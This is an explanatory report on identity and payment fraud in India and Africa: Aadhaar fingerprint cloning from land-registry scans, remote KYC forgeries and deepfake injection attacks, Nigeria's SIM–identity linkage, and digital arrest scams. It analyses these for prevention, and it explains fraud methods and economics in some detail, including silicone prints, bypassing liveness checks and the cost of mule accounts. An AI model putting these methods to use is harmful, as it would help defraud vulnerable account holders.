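Scanners did better in certification tests. STQC's *Summary of Performance Testing for Authentication Device (Finger Print Scanner) Certification* reports on 36 products that more than 5,000 Delhi residents tried in July 2012. All but seven rejected fewer than 1.5 per cent of genuine fingers. But the testers compared people only with their own records, so they did not measure how many impostors the same settings would have let in.

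The following example shows the effect of a threshold at India's scale. It assumes that in one month customers make 87 million genuine withdrawal attempts and thieves make 100,000 using stolen Aadhaar numbers and their own fingers. The middle row uses the field-test rates after three tries. The rejection rates in the other rows are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | False acceptance | False rejection | Thieves let in | Customers turned away |
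|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 100 | 1.3 million |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 | 2.47% | 10 | 2.1 million |
| Strict | 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 1 | 3.5 million |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one would prevent nine thefts, worth about 25,000 rupees at the average withdrawal, and turn away more than a million extra customers. The loose setting looks best on these figures, but thieves would adapt to it. With false acceptance at one in 1,000, a dishonest agent with 1,000 stolen Aadhaar numbers could expect one success using only their own finger, and more with a longer list. A system with a loose threshold therefore also has to limit failed attempts on each scanner.

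The AePS thieves used copies of the account holders' fingerprints. A good copy scores highly at any reasonable threshold, so the thieves did not depend on such errors.

### Thumbprints from the land registry

On 8 May 2023, Ramanjinappa registered a plot of land at Doddaballapura, near Bengaluru. Thieves later withdrew money from his bank account through AePS. According to South First's *'Aadhaar-enabled' cheating*, police told him that the thieves had probably downloaded his documents from Kaveri 2.0, Karnataka's property registration portal. The documents carried his thumb impressions and Aadhaar details. The thieves then moulded the thumbprint in silicone rubber, which let them withdraw up to 10,000 rupees at a time and 25,000 a day.

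Ramanjinappa swore that he had given nobody a one-time code and had received no suspicious calls. This is probably true, because AePS did not ask for a code and the thieves had no need to contact him. South First's *Bengaluru cops clamp down on cybercrime using biometrics from land records* reports that dishonest agents with access to the portal sold each victim's thumbprint and Aadhaar number for at least 5,000 rupees. That price is a high *c* in the profit formula, well above the average AePS withdrawal, so the fraud was profitable only against people with savings. Land registries are useful for finding such people. In Haryana, the mother of the YouTuber Pushpendra Singh found her account empty soon after the family had deposited money from a land sale, according to Scroll's *Stolen fingerprints, empty bank accounts*.

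In Mangaluru, also in Karnataka, 60 people complained of thefts after registering property at the same office. Udayavani's *Cybertheft using stolen biometric data* (2023) reports that police had opened only ten cases by November 2023 and that the main suspect was still at large. Bengaluru police had arrested two men from the northern state of Bihar in October 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *Rise in Aadhaar biometric fraud keeps cops on their toes* (2023). India's cybercrime centre traced most AePS fraud to Bihar and neighbouring Jharkhand. If banks treated a withdrawal in Bihar from a Karnataka account as a warning sign and blocked it, they would also block legitimate withdrawals, because many of the people who rely on AePS are migrant workers far from their home branch.

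Counts of the thefts vary widely. Citizens had reported about 29,000 AePS fraud incidents on the national cybercrime portal by July 2024, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024). Biometric Update's *India's Aadhaar payment system AePS sees rising financial fraud cases* attributes 11 per cent of online financial scams in 2023 to AePS. The cybercrime helpline received 1.3 million complaints that year, so AePS would account for about 143,000 if the percentage applied to all of them, but the cybercrime centre may have calculated the share from a narrower set of cases. The 29,000 figure covers only reported incidents, and the crime statistics bureau does not count biometric cloning separately.

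The newest figures, from banks, are in the Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). It lists 366 AePS and other Aadhaar-related frauds in the year to March 2025, worth 3.2 million rupees, and 3,319 the next year, worth 21.9 million rupees (about $250,000). These made up more than half of all the digital payment frauds that banks reported in 2025–26, but only 6 per cent of the money. The ninefold rise is hard to interpret. Since July 2024 banks have reported only cases they conclude were frauds on the bank itself, and the ministry does not list AePS separately before 2024–25, so the first count may be incomplete. With more than a billion withdrawals a year, 3,319 frauds is about one for every 350,000 withdrawals, but many victims' losses probably never enter this count.

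Customers kept using the service despite the thefts. IANS's *Aadhaar-based cash deposits jump 42-fold in four years, RBI report shows* (2026) cites figures of 550 to 630 million withdrawals in every half-year from 2022 to mid-2026. For many users, the alternative is a long trip to a bank branch.

### Who pays when a fingerprint is stolen

A bank can replace a stolen card and a customer can change a PIN, but nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. Srinivas Kodali, a technology researcher whom Scroll interviewed, compares the Aadhaar number to a username and the fingerprint to a password that is public and that its owner cannot change. Switching to another finger doesn't help, because UIDAI has all ten on record and will still accept the stolen print.

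Many victims had never chosen to use AePS. In 2017 the government ordered bank customers to link their accounts to Aadhaar. Linking an account switched on AePS automatically, whereas customers generally have to ask for a debit card or internet banking. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that banks could not require the link, but according to Scroll, banks still did not let people unlink their accounts.

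AePS theft is clearly unauthorised fraud, since the victim takes no part in the payment. Under the Reserve Bank's 2017 rules, customers bear no loss if the bank was at fault, or if the fault lay elsewhere in the system and they report it within three working days of hearing from the bank. Their share of the loss grows if they report later. This protects people who receive and read text alerts, but others learn of the theft when a branch next prints their passbook, as Singh's mother did.

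*My ordeal with Aadhaar fingerprint fraud* recounts how a contributor to the personal finance site freefincal recovered stolen money. The writer spotted a 10,000-rupee "micro ATM" withdrawal on a statement, looked up the term, then checked the whole family's accounts and found more withdrawals. Being able to read a statement and knowing how to press a claim helps victims recover their money.

In most of these cases no single institution clearly caused the loss. The land registry published the thumbprint, the agent accepted a rubber finger, the agent's bank had chosen the scanner, and UIDAI confirmed the match. Victims file claims with their own bank, which had no contact with the thief. The Ministry of Finance's *Aadhaar-enabled Payment System* (2023) cites UIDAI's statement that nobody had reported cloning of Aadhaar data. This may be true of UIDAI's servers, but the Reserve Bank believed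 that the Aadhaar numbers and prints came mainly from land and property records, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Cyber Fraud* (2024).

### What the countermeasures did

In February 2023 the home ministry's cybercrime centre warned states that criminals were collecting data from registry websites, and told the states to mask fingerprints on documents they uploaded. Masking protects people who register property afterwards, but not those whose documents criminals have already downloaded.

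UIDAI's main response was a liveness check. The older method sent only the list of minutiae, which is the same whether it comes from skin or silicone. The newer one also sends an image of the finger, which UIDAI's machine-learning software examines for signs of a copy. Such detectors typically look for missing sweat pores, air bubbles or unnaturally smooth ridges. The finance ministry announced in July 2023 that UIDAI had rolled out the check. A year later the ministry was still reporting that UIDAI had "advised" banks to use it.

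Neither reply gives the share of copies that the software catches or the share of living fingers that it mistakes for copies. If it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of living fingers, it would turn away about 870,000 customers a month at the current volume of withdrawals, often the same people whose worn prints already cause trouble.

A liveness check also cannot stop fraud that uses the victim's own live finger. Article 14's *How an Aadhaar fraud forces the poor into paying for welfare schemes* describes bank agents who asked customers to press the scanner several times, without telling them that the extra presses signed them up for insurance. In October 2026 Delhi Police arrested two men who had allegedly run fake health camps, where villagers gave their Aadhaar details and biometrics in person. The men allegedly used these to activate more than 3,000 e-SIMs, which are SIM cards that a phone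 downloads, and sold them on. Police linked the lines to frauds worth 26.4 million rupees (about $300,000), according to Rediff's *Fake Health Camps Used For Aadhaar-eSIM Cyber Fraud* (2026).

UIDAI also lets people lock their biometrics, so that any fingerprint check fails until they unlock them. WebJosh's *How fraudsters stole money using Aadhar number and finger prints on documents* describes how people in Karnataka started doing this at the registry before giving their thumbprints. Locking is effective for people who rarely use Aadhaar, but someone who collects rations or signs in to work by fingerprint would have to keep unlocking it. The security researcher Srikanth Lakshmanan suggested to Scroll that customers should instead be able to block AePS at their bank without locking Aadhaar itself. By July 2024 the authorities had advised banks to offer that option, but customers still have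 to know that AePS exists to switch it off.

The payments corporation capped AePS withdrawals at 50,000 rupees a month. The cap limits what thieves can take from a landowner, but it doesn't protect the many poorer customers who never have that much in their accounts. Agents must now also confirm each transaction with their own biometric, so police can trace every withdrawal to an agent.

The Reserve Bank of India's directions, *Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025), also concentrate on agents. From January 2026 a bank must carry out the same identity checks on the people who run its AePS terminals as on its customers, unless it has already vetted them as bank agents. It must repeat the checks on any operator who has been inactive for three months, and monitor transactions continuously, with limits that reflect the operator's location and the volume and speed of withdrawals. These rules make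 it harder for a thief to become an operator or borrow a dormant terminal. The directions do not cover the quality of scanners, the automatic activation of AePS or compensation for victims. They had been in force for only three months when the latest fraud count ended, so their effect cannot yet be measured.

Face authentication needs only a phone camera. The electronics ministry recommends it for old people and manual workers, whose fingerprints often wear away. In September 2026 UIDAI released a kit that lets banks and businesses build face checks into their own systems (Business Today, *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access*, 2026). Aadhaar now handles about 100 million authentications a day across all methods, and UIDAI is preparing for as many as 300 million.

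### Generated prints and faces

The police accounts of AePS theft describe thieves using downloaded documents and silicone, and show no sign of generative AI. So far, AI has mostly helped the people trying to stop this fraud, but it could help thieves in at least two ways.

Criminals could use AI to search thousands of scanned deeds for pages that carry both a thumbprint and an Aadhaar number, a job that dishonest agents seem to have done by hand. If the price of a victim's data fell from 5,000 rupees to 50, people with small balances would become worth robbing. Image models might also sharpen a smudged thumbprint, although they could invent ridges that the real finger does not have. Masking the documents would prevent both uses.

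Thieves could also generate a fingerprint that belongs to nobody. In 2018 Philip Bontrager and colleagues at New York University and Michigan State University trained an image generator to draw fingerprints that match as many strangers as possible. When the matcher was set to accept one ordinary impostor in 1,000, their best print matched more than a fifth of the people in the test set. When it was set to accept one in 10,000, the print matched about 1 per cent. At that stricter setting, a thief with such a print would need around 100 stolen Aadhaar numbers for one success, instead of 10,000 with their own finger, and would not need any victim's fingerprint. The experiment used the small partial prints that phone sensors capture, and AePS scanners read more of the finger, so the real advantage is probably much smaller. The thief would also have to make the print in silicone and get it past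 the liveness check.

India may solve the problem of worn fingerprints by moving to face recognition, but AI can forge faces more easily than fingerprints. Photographs are easier to find than fingerprints, and a deepfake can blink or turn its head on request. According to The Wire, Delhi Police told UIDAI that colour printouts of people could fool one of its checks. A generated video is harder to spot than a printout, particularly if the attacker can feed it straight into the app in place of the camera's picture. The selfie checks that companies use when customers open accounts remotely are exposed to the same attack.

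### The people the scanner turns away

In 2018 UIDAI told the Supreme Court that 6 per cent of fingerprint checks and 8.54 per cent of iris checks failed, as Bar and Bench reported. For government services, about 12 per cent of authentications failed, up from under 4 per cent in 2013, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. Some of these failures presumably came from impostors or mistyped numbers. UIDAI maintained that a failed check does not deprive anyone of benefits, because officials must then use another method, such as a one-time code, or record the case as an exception.

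The best evidence on whether that happens comes from a study of subsidised food rations in Jharkhand, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025). As the state introduced fingerprint scanners in ration shops, the researchers randomised which areas got them first, in an experiment that covered some 15 million people. The scanners alone did not reduce theft from the programme. The value of food received fell by about 10 per cent among households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

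The state then used the scanners' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left over, and cut the shop's next delivery by that amount. Theft fell substantially, but so did the rations that genuine households received, partly because some dealers had already sold the grain and passed the shortage on to their customers. During the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

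Much of this harm came from missing links between databases and an accounting rule that punished customers for what dealers had done, rather than from false rejections, so a better scanner or a more accurate face check would not have prevented it. The scanners achieved little on their own because ration fraud often involves a real customer who receives less than the register records. A fingerprint proves that the customer came, but not how much grain the dealer handed over. AePS agents who short-change customers exploit the same gap.

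The government nevertheless has a serious case for Aadhaar. The system gave people without papers a way to prove who they were, and it was meant to clear invented names from welfare rolls. UIDAI (2012) reported that it could not capture usable biometrics from only 0.14 per cent of people, and that it checked those cases by hand. Theft in Jharkhand did fall once the state used the data, and what is no longer stolen can go to the poor.

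The Supreme Court weighed these claims in September 2018 and upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. The majority allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits. Justice Sikri reasoned that the many people who gain should not lose out because the system excludes a few, according to Firstpost's *Aadhaar verdict live updates* (2018). Under the judgment, officials must not deny a benefit because authentication fails, and must accept other proof of identity, according to a summary by India's state auditor, the CAG. Private companies such as banks and phone operators could no longer demand Aadhaar authentication, Doshi (2018) noted in *India Supreme Court Rules Aadhar Constitutional, but Sets Limits*. Parliament partly reversed this in 2019 by letting customers use Aadhaar voluntarily for bank accounts and SIM cards.

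Justice Chandrachud dissented. He held that the programme had failed to fix flaws that excluded eligible people, that UIDAI was not accountable for the accuracy of its data and that the Act did not address its liability, according to BloombergQuint. He wrote that the dignity of individuals should not depend on algorithms. He and the majority differed largely over how far to trust the exceptions. The majority considered the error rate tolerable because of the duty to accept other proof. But regulations had required exception procedures since 2016, and people in Jharkhand still lost their rations. The evidence favours the dissent on that question, though it does not show that Aadhaar did more harm than good overall.

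In August 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the government had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits when biometric checks failed. The electronics ministry replied with a list of alternatives to fingerprints but cited no survey and gave no number. Since October 2026 households have needed a biometric check to refill subsidised cooking gas. Burt (2026) argues in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* that this rule leaves little of the scheme voluntary.

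## Fake identities at account opening

Besides using SIM swaps and copied fingerprints to get into existing accounts, fraudsters open new ones in false names. They use some to receive stolen money and others to take out loans they will not repay. Opening such an account once required deceiving a clerk or agent in person. Many banks, lenders and wallet providers now do their KYC checks remotely, so the applicant sends pictures from a phone and software decides within minutes. This saves people a trip to a branch, but generative AI can forge most of the images these checks rely on.

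### From a photographed card to an approved account

The applicant starts by photographing an identity card. Software reads the name, number and date of birth, compares the layout with that of genuine cards and looks for signs of editing. A good forgery can pass because nobody feels the plastic or tilts the card to see the hologram. Forgers often alter only the portrait on a real card. Smile ID, which sells identity checks to businesses across Africa, saw signs of altered portraits rise by 250 per cent in 2025 (*2026 Digital Identity Fraud in Africa Report*). The software still catches photocopies, photographs of a screen and clumsy edits. It can also catch forgeries that look too clean, since photographs of genuine cards usually have some glare and blur.

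Next the applicant takes a selfie. Software converts the selfie and the card portrait into lists of numbers that describe each face, and accepts the pair if the lists are similar enough. This catches most people who use a stolen card with its original portrait. It doesn't catch people who have replaced the portrait with their own face or a generated one, because the two pictures then match. The company can also search for the same face among earlier applicants. By doing this, Smile ID traced more than 160,000 attempts in one month to 100 faces.

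The next step is a liveness check, in which some apps ask the applicant to blink or turn their head and others examine the picture for the texture of paper or the glow of a screen. These checks catch printed photographs and most replayed videos, but a deepfake can make the requested movement. If the attacker also replaces the camera's feed with a generated video, in what the industry calls an injection attack, there is no paper or screen to detect. The company can also check whether the pictures came from a real camera on a real phone, and whether that phone has sent many other applications. Its software can collect this information inside an app, but a picture uploaded to a website carries much less of it.

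Where the government allows it, the company also queries an official database. The simplest query checks that the identity number exists and matches the name and date of birth. This exposes invented people and synthetic identities whose invented details conflict with the register, but not a thief who has somebody else's complete details. A stronger query compares the selfie with the photograph in the government's files. Replacing the portrait on the card does not defeat this check, so the attacker has to imitate the real person's face.

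Finally, software combines the results and approves the application, rejects it or refers it to a human reviewer. None of these steps catches a real person who passes the checks honestly and then hands the account to someone else.

### Checking people who have few records

In countries where adults normally have long paper and credit histories, a company can also check for records such as a credit file or an old address, which an invented person usually lacks. This check works badly where many honest applicants don't have such records either.

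Let *p* be the share of applicants who are fake, *a* the share of fake applicants without a credit file and *b* the share of genuine applicants without one. The chance that an applicant without a file is fake is then

***pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)**

Suppose one applicant in 50 is fake and 90 per cent of fake applicants have no file. If 10 per cent of genuine applicants also lack one, a missing file raises the chance that an applicant is fake from 2 per cent to about 16 per cent, which justifies a closer look. If 80 per cent of genuine applicants lack one, the chance rises only to 2.2 per cent, and a lender that refused everyone without a file would turn away about 44 genuine applicants for each fake one.

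Unlinked official registers cause a similar problem. If the office that records deaths does not tell the office that issues identity numbers, a dead person's number will still pass a simple check. INTERPOL (2026) notes that African countries run incompatible identity systems, so criminals can steal an identity in one country and use it to open an account in another.

Leaks weaken the simple query further because they let applicants supply someone else's name and matching number, so a match proves little about who is applying. INTERPOL cites data from the security firm S2W showing that African material on dark web forums, mostly identity documents, SIM card PINs and account details, rose 62 per cent in a year. A breach at Namibia's national telecoms company in December 2024 exposed about 500,000 records.

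Smile ID reports that companies in Nigeria and South Africa have a standard way to check a face remotely against official records, while those in Kenya, Uganda and Zambia mostly rely on pictures of documents. Of the checks it rejected for suspected fraud in 2025, 60 per cent in East Africa failed because of the document and only 8 per cent because somebody tried to fool the liveness check. In Southern Africa, 87 per cent failed at the face check. In West Africa, 13 per cent failed because of the document.

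These figures suggest that a queryable database pushes fraudsters from forging cards to imitating faces, which is usually harder. However, Smile ID clients that buy only document checks can reject people only over their documents, so part of the regional difference comes from what clients bought.

### Nigeria's link between SIM cards and identity numbers

Nigeria tried to keep false identities out of the phone network. In December 2020 the government banned the sale and registration of new SIM cards and gave subscribers until 30 December to link their lines to a National Identification Number (NIN), according to Techpoint Africa. It extended the deadline several times. Operators barred 50 million unlinked lines in February 2024 and another 40 million in March, BusinessDay reports. The March cut-off caused so much unrest that the authorities suspended the policy until September, according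 to Tech Economy. The final deadline was 14 September 2024, and operators barred a further 24.8 million lines.

Press reports, such as Breezynews' *NIN–SIM policy erases 59.7m phone lines, NCC reveals*, often credit the policy with removing 59.7 million lines. The number comes from the Nigerian Communications Commission's *2024 Subscriber/Network Performance Report* (2025), which shows active lines falling from 224.7 million to 164.9 million during 2024. The commission attributes the fall to both the removal of unlinked SIM cards and the correction of one operator's figures. According to a commission document seen by BusinessDay, this operator had wrongly counted as active about 40 million lines that had earned no revenue for 90 days.

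The commission did not name the operator, but Glo's total fell from 61.6 million lines to 20.1 million, more than two-thirds of the national decline. The two largest networks, MTN and Airtel, lost only 7.6 million between them. Many customers presumably linked their barred lines and came back, so the net fall understates how many people the policy affected. That fall also greatly overstates the number of fake identities, because it includes Glo's dormant lines and lines belonging to real people who had not yet obtained an identity number.

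INTERPOL says that the policy "significantly reduced fraud in 2024" and that the hotspots then shifted to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania. Its evidence for the fall is a newspaper story about the erased phone lines. Its evidence for the shift comes from Sumsub, another company that sells identity checks, whose figures show Nigeria improving later than INTERPOL says.

OCCRP's *Identity Fraud in Africa Rises Sharply, Deepfakes Lead* (2024) reported that Sumsub considered Nigeria Africa's leading hotspot for identity fraud, at 5.91 per cent. The article describes this figure as Nigeria's share of the region's fraud, but it was almost certainly the share of Nigerian checks that Sumsub judged fraudulent, because Sumsub later reported a 54 per cent fall in that rate, to 2.7 per cent. The big drop came later in 2025, since the rate was still 4.44 per cent in the first quarter, slightly higher than a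 year earlier, according to Nairametrics' *AI-driven ID fraud surges in Africa as traditional scams decline* (2025).

A fall after the final deadline is consistent with the policy having helped. But IT-Online reports that Sumsub's rate also fell in 2025 by 42 per cent in Kenya and 60 per cent in Algeria, and Nigeria's policy cannot explain those falls. Mali's rate more than doubled to 4.9 per cent, Cameroon's rose by 18 per cent to the same level, and Tanzania's reached 5 per cent. These changes do not show that fraudsters moved there from Nigeria. INTERPOL's figures generally need care. It reports that 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards were detected in Kenya in 2025, but this appears to be the Fuliza case of January 2022 with the wrong date.

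Linking SIM cards to national identity numbers (NINs) also made genuine numbers more valuable. According to Smile ID, Nigeria's financial crimes agency has warned that criminals are harvesting NINs, bank verification numbers and passport photographs on a large scale. A fraudster who buys a real person's NIN can register a SIM card that meets every requirement of the policy.

### What the identity-check companies count

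Most statistics on deepfakes and fake identities in Africa come from companies that sell protection against them. The reported rates differ widely because the companies count different things.

| Company | What it counts | Rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smile ID | Checks on its African clients' customers that it rejected for suspected fraud, including checks at login | 22% |
| Sumsub | Checks on its clients' customers that it judged fraudulent | 2.2% worldwide, 5.0% in Tanzania |
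| TransUnion | Suspected digital fraud in Africa | 2.6% |

The TransUnion figure comes from the *H1 2026 Update* (2026) by TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells fraud checks. Smile ID's rate is more than eight times higher, but the gap reflects differences in definitions more than differences in crime. Rejected applicants are only suspected of fraud, and some were probably honest people with a bad photograph. The companies also count attempts rather than people. Smile ID handled more than 200 million checks in 2025, or about 17 million a month, so the group with 100 faces alone made up about 1 per cent of a month's checks.

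The share of fraud that involves AI depends even more on what each company counts. Smile ID reports that 69 per cent of confirmed face fraud used AI to create or alter the face. That figure comes from thousands of cases its analysts reviewed, a small fraction of the about 44 million rejected checks that a 22 per cent rejection rate implies. Analysts probably saw more of the difficult cases, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for the rest. Sumsub (2025) found that AI tools produced 2 per cent of the fake documents it caught in 2025, up from none the year before.

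Growth rates make the problem look larger. *African economies face uneven fortunes in combating fraud* (Sibanda, 2025) reports that deepfake attempts in Tanzania rose by 317 per cent but still made up only 0.71 per cent of fraud attempts. At Sumsub's overall fraud rate for Tanzania, that is about one check in 2,800. The Herald Ghana's *Deepfake incidents rise 88% in Nigeria, 74% in Ghana* (2026) covers the latest Sumsub figures, and its headline also reports a 291 per cent rise for Côte d'Ivoire, again without giving counts. Smile ID counted fewer than 200 deepfake attempts a month in Southern Africa in 2024 and more than 3,000 a month by the end of 2025.

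Some of the exaggeration comes from the press. The Biometric Update headline *87% of failed biometric verifications in Southern Africa due to AI spoofing* combines two of Smile ID's categories. In 47 per cent of rejections, the selfie did not match the claimed identity, as happens when somebody uses a borrowed card. The other 40 per cent were attempts to fool the check, which include ordinary photographs and videos as well as deepfakes.

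The sellers' claims also need checking. Smile ID caught 126,000 duplicate identities in 2025, compared with 21,000 and 52,000 in the two previous years. That is about 70 per cent more than the two years combined. Smile ID states this correctly in one part of its report, but elsewhere it says the number "nearly tripled" the combined total. The company also emphasises that its mobile software caught nearly 90 per cent of suspected fraud in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2023. This may be because the software works well, or only because more clients installed it.

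The companies have an interest in making the threat look large, but they also see attacks that nobody else can count. Together, their figures suggest that AI-made faces are spreading quickly from a low base and that most fake applications still rely on cheaper methods. In Sumsub's data on online gambling in Africa, 97 per cent of detected fraud failed at the face check. According to IT-Online, the company concludes that criminals mostly use real people's details instead of forging documents. Gambling sites attract people who want several sign-up bonuses, so the pattern may not hold for banks.

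None of these figures shows how well the checks work on African or South Asian faces. In independent tests of 189 face-matching programs in 2019, NIST found that many confused two different people from West or East Africa far more often than two from Eastern Europe, in some cases about 100 times as often. A company that uses such a program with its standard threshold would let more people open accounts with somebody else's ID card.

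Deepfake detectors can have similar gaps. Loc Trinh and Yan Liu of the University of Southern California tested three in 2021 on sets of faces balanced by race and sex and found error rates that differed between groups by up to 10.7 percentage points. Both studies predate today's detectors and deepfakes. A bank in Lagos or Lahore would need a test on images of its own customers' faces, taken with the phones they use.

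### Mule accounts and borrowers who do not exist

A false account often becomes more valuable to fraudsters after a few months, because its history makes it look trustworthy. Smile ID describes groups that collect accounts in bulk, leave them idle or make small ordinary payments, and then use them to move stolen money in short bursts, a practice it calls identity farming. Banks then have to find these accounts from their payment patterns. A check at sign-up confirms who opened the account but not who controls it later, and Smile ID saw five times as many suspected fraud attempts at login and other later checks as at sign-up.

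Many mule accounts belong to real people. INTERPOL describes recruiters who advertise jobs for "financial agents" and ask applicants to pass money through their own accounts. It cites a survey in which almost 77 per cent of Africans who had been exposed to fraud knew of money muling, but only 12 per cent understood the legal consequences. These account holders use their own identities, so a better document check or deepfake detector would not help.

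Sumsub also estimates that 8 per cent of approved customers in India, 10 per cent in Australia and 17 per cent in Cambodia belonged to fraud networks, according to AAP's *Annual Sumsub Report Reveals Synthetic Personal Data in APAC Soars 142% YoY*. These rates apply only to Sumsub's clients. If they are roughly right, Australia's fuller records did not keep such customers out.

Fraudsters target lenders because phone loans are decided quickly and because, as the Fuliza case showed, they can build up a credit score for an invented customer. If the identity belongs to a real person, lenders and banks may later reject that person's own application as a duplicate.

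Smile ID found that suspected fraud in digital lending and pay-later services in Southern Africa peaked in the fourth week of the month, at 7.4 per cent of checks compared with 6.2 per cent in the first. It attributes this to tighter household budgets. Tight budgets before payday would not affect an organised gang, so some of these cases may be ordinary people borrowing under a relative's name.

### Low-limit accounts for people without papers

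Stricter checks also shut out honest people. Nigeria had enrolled just over 126 million people in its identity database by September 2025, according to Breezynews, and the telecoms regulator puts the population at 216 million. Many of the other 90 million are children, but no adult among them can legally keep a SIM card in their own name. Smile ID acknowledges that its newer AI models for detecting deepfakes, used alone, reject too many genuine customers whose pictures are unusual. People with old phones or poor lighting are more likely to send such pictures.

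Many regulators use tiered know-your-customer (KYC) rules, under which a provider asks for little proof of identity from customers who accept low account limits and for more as the limits rise. In India, for example, a person without official papers can open a "small account" with a signed photograph, in front of a bank officer. The balance cannot exceed 50,000 rupees, and withdrawals and transfers cannot exceed 10,000 rupees a month.

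Low limits make an account less useful to a criminal, but a launderer can get around them by opening many accounts. Under India's limits, taking out 1 million rupees in a month would require 100 accounts. If each false account cost 500 rupees to open, the accounts would cost 50,000 rupees, or 5 per cent of the money. If software reduced the cost to 20 rupees, they would cost 0.2 per cent. Limits therefore protect the system only if it remains hard to open many accounts. India makes it hard by requiring a bank officer to be present, so customers have to travel to the bank. A remote service would instead have to check whether the same face or phone had been used to open other accounts.

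Nigeria's central bank introduced tiered accounts in 2013 and let customers open the lowest tier without an identity number. In December 2023 it reversed this and ordered providers to freeze accounts that had neither a National Identification Number (NIN) nor a bank verification number. The change removed an easy source of mule accounts, but it also excluded people without either number, whom the lowest tier was meant to serve.

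Smile ID recommends keeping light checks for accounts with low limits and applying the strongest checks to services such as cryptocurrency and international transfers, where criminals can move money abroad quickly and make use of even small accounts. The company sells the stronger checks, but the advice is sensible. Providers could also let people without papers open a low-limit account with an agent, who takes their photograph so that the provider can search for the same face elsewhere. This needs no identity number, and a customer who later obtains one can move to a higher limit. However, it depends on the agent, who may be as open to bribery as those who already register SIM cards in other people's names.

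## Scams that persuade the account holder to pay

A fraudster with a false account needs money to move through it, and the simplest source is often a real customer who agrees to pay. In authorised fraud, a deceived customer pays from their own phone with their own PIN, so the payment passes all the provider's identity checks. The provider has no obvious way to automatically distinguish it from any other transfer to a new recipient.

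Who makes the transfer sometimes determines the type of fraud, and with it the victim's chance of a refund. If a caller persuades a customer to read out a one-time code and then makes the transfer, the fraud is unauthorised, even though the conversation may have been much like one that persuades a customer to pay.

### The wrong-transfer call

Ella Baby, a mobile money user in Ghana, received a text that 780 cedis (about $60) had reached her account. Within minutes she had three calls from an unknown number. She checked her balance and found the account empty, MyJoyOnline reports.

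The caller claims to have sent money to the wrong number, perhaps for a hospital bill or school fees, and asks for it back. A victim who doesn't check their balance sends 780 cedis of their own money, which the fraudster withdraws at an agent or passes to a mule account. In another version, the fraudster really does send the money, so a balance check does not help. The fraudster collects the "refund" and then asks the provider to reverse the original payment as well. The safe response in both versions is to send nothing and let the caller ask the provider for a reversal.

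The mistaken-payment story suits mobile money because receipts arrive by text, so a fake one appears among genuine ones, and people do mistype phone numbers. Victims think they are returning somebody else's money, so honest people are the most likely to send it. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025), a study of Indian scams, calls this tactic norm activation because the scammer appeals to the victim's sense of what they ought to do.

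Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can You Spot a Scam?* tested how well Kenyans recognise scam texts. In an online survey, 1,000 people judged 12 real texts, some of them scams and others routine messages from banks and mobile money providers. They got 8.6 right on average, compared with the 6 expected from guessing. Only 2 per cent got all 12 right, and 11 per cent got 6 or fewer. People who used digital finance more did slightly better.

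### Digital arrest

In a digital arrest scam, callers convince the victim that Indian police can arrest people by video call. Police cannot do this, as the national cybercrime centre reminded the public in an October 2024 advisory (Rediff, 2024). *Digital Arrest* (2025), by the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, and the Consulate General of India in Hong Kong describe much the same sequence of steps in the scam.

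1. A caller claims that a parcel in the victim's name contains illegal goods, or asks to verify KYC details.
2. The caller, or a colleague who takes over, poses as an officer of the police, customs or a federal agency and accuses the victim of money laundering or drug trafficking.
3. The gang sends forged warrants and doctored videos. It may also fake the number that appears on the victim's phone.
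4. The "officer" orders the victim to stay on a video call, sometimes for a very long time, and to tell neither family nor a lawyer.
5. The victim pays a "fine" or "security deposit" to avoid arrest or a frozen bank account.
6. The gang splits the money between several accounts and moves it abroad.

The isolation in step 4 is essential because almost any friend or relative would tell the victim to hang up. It is also labor-intensive, since someone has to stay on the line.

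In August 2024 a gang staged a fake online Supreme Court hearing for Sri Paul Oswal, the 82-year-old chairman of a textile company, with a man posing as the Chief Justice. Oswal paid 70 million rupees (about $800,000). *What Kind Of People Believe They Can Get Arrested On Mobile?* (Jain, 2026) reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant expressed shock in October 2026 that people believed such callers. *SC issues 13-point directions to fight digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court's case on these scams began in October 2025 with a letter from an elderly couple. NITI Aayog lists senior officials, journalists and security staff among the targets, so naivety is a poor explanation. The scams can seem plausible because Indian courts do hold hearings by video and banks do call customers about KYC.

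The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) counts 39,925 reports of digital arrest and related crimes in 2022 and 123,672 in 2024. The gangs behind these scams looked for people with savings, and the average loss rose from about 22,800 rupees in 2022 to 156,500 (about $1,800) in 2024, more than a hundred times the average UPI payment.

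### What generative AI changes

Scammers put a lot of work into choosing victims. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in South-East Asia, many of them trafficked workers. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend people online for weeks and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of staff found victims and built their trust. They asked strangers about their age, job, city and investment experience, and the team decided whom to keep. A chatbot could ask those questions and sort the answers, or start from leaked customer records, which would already show who had money.

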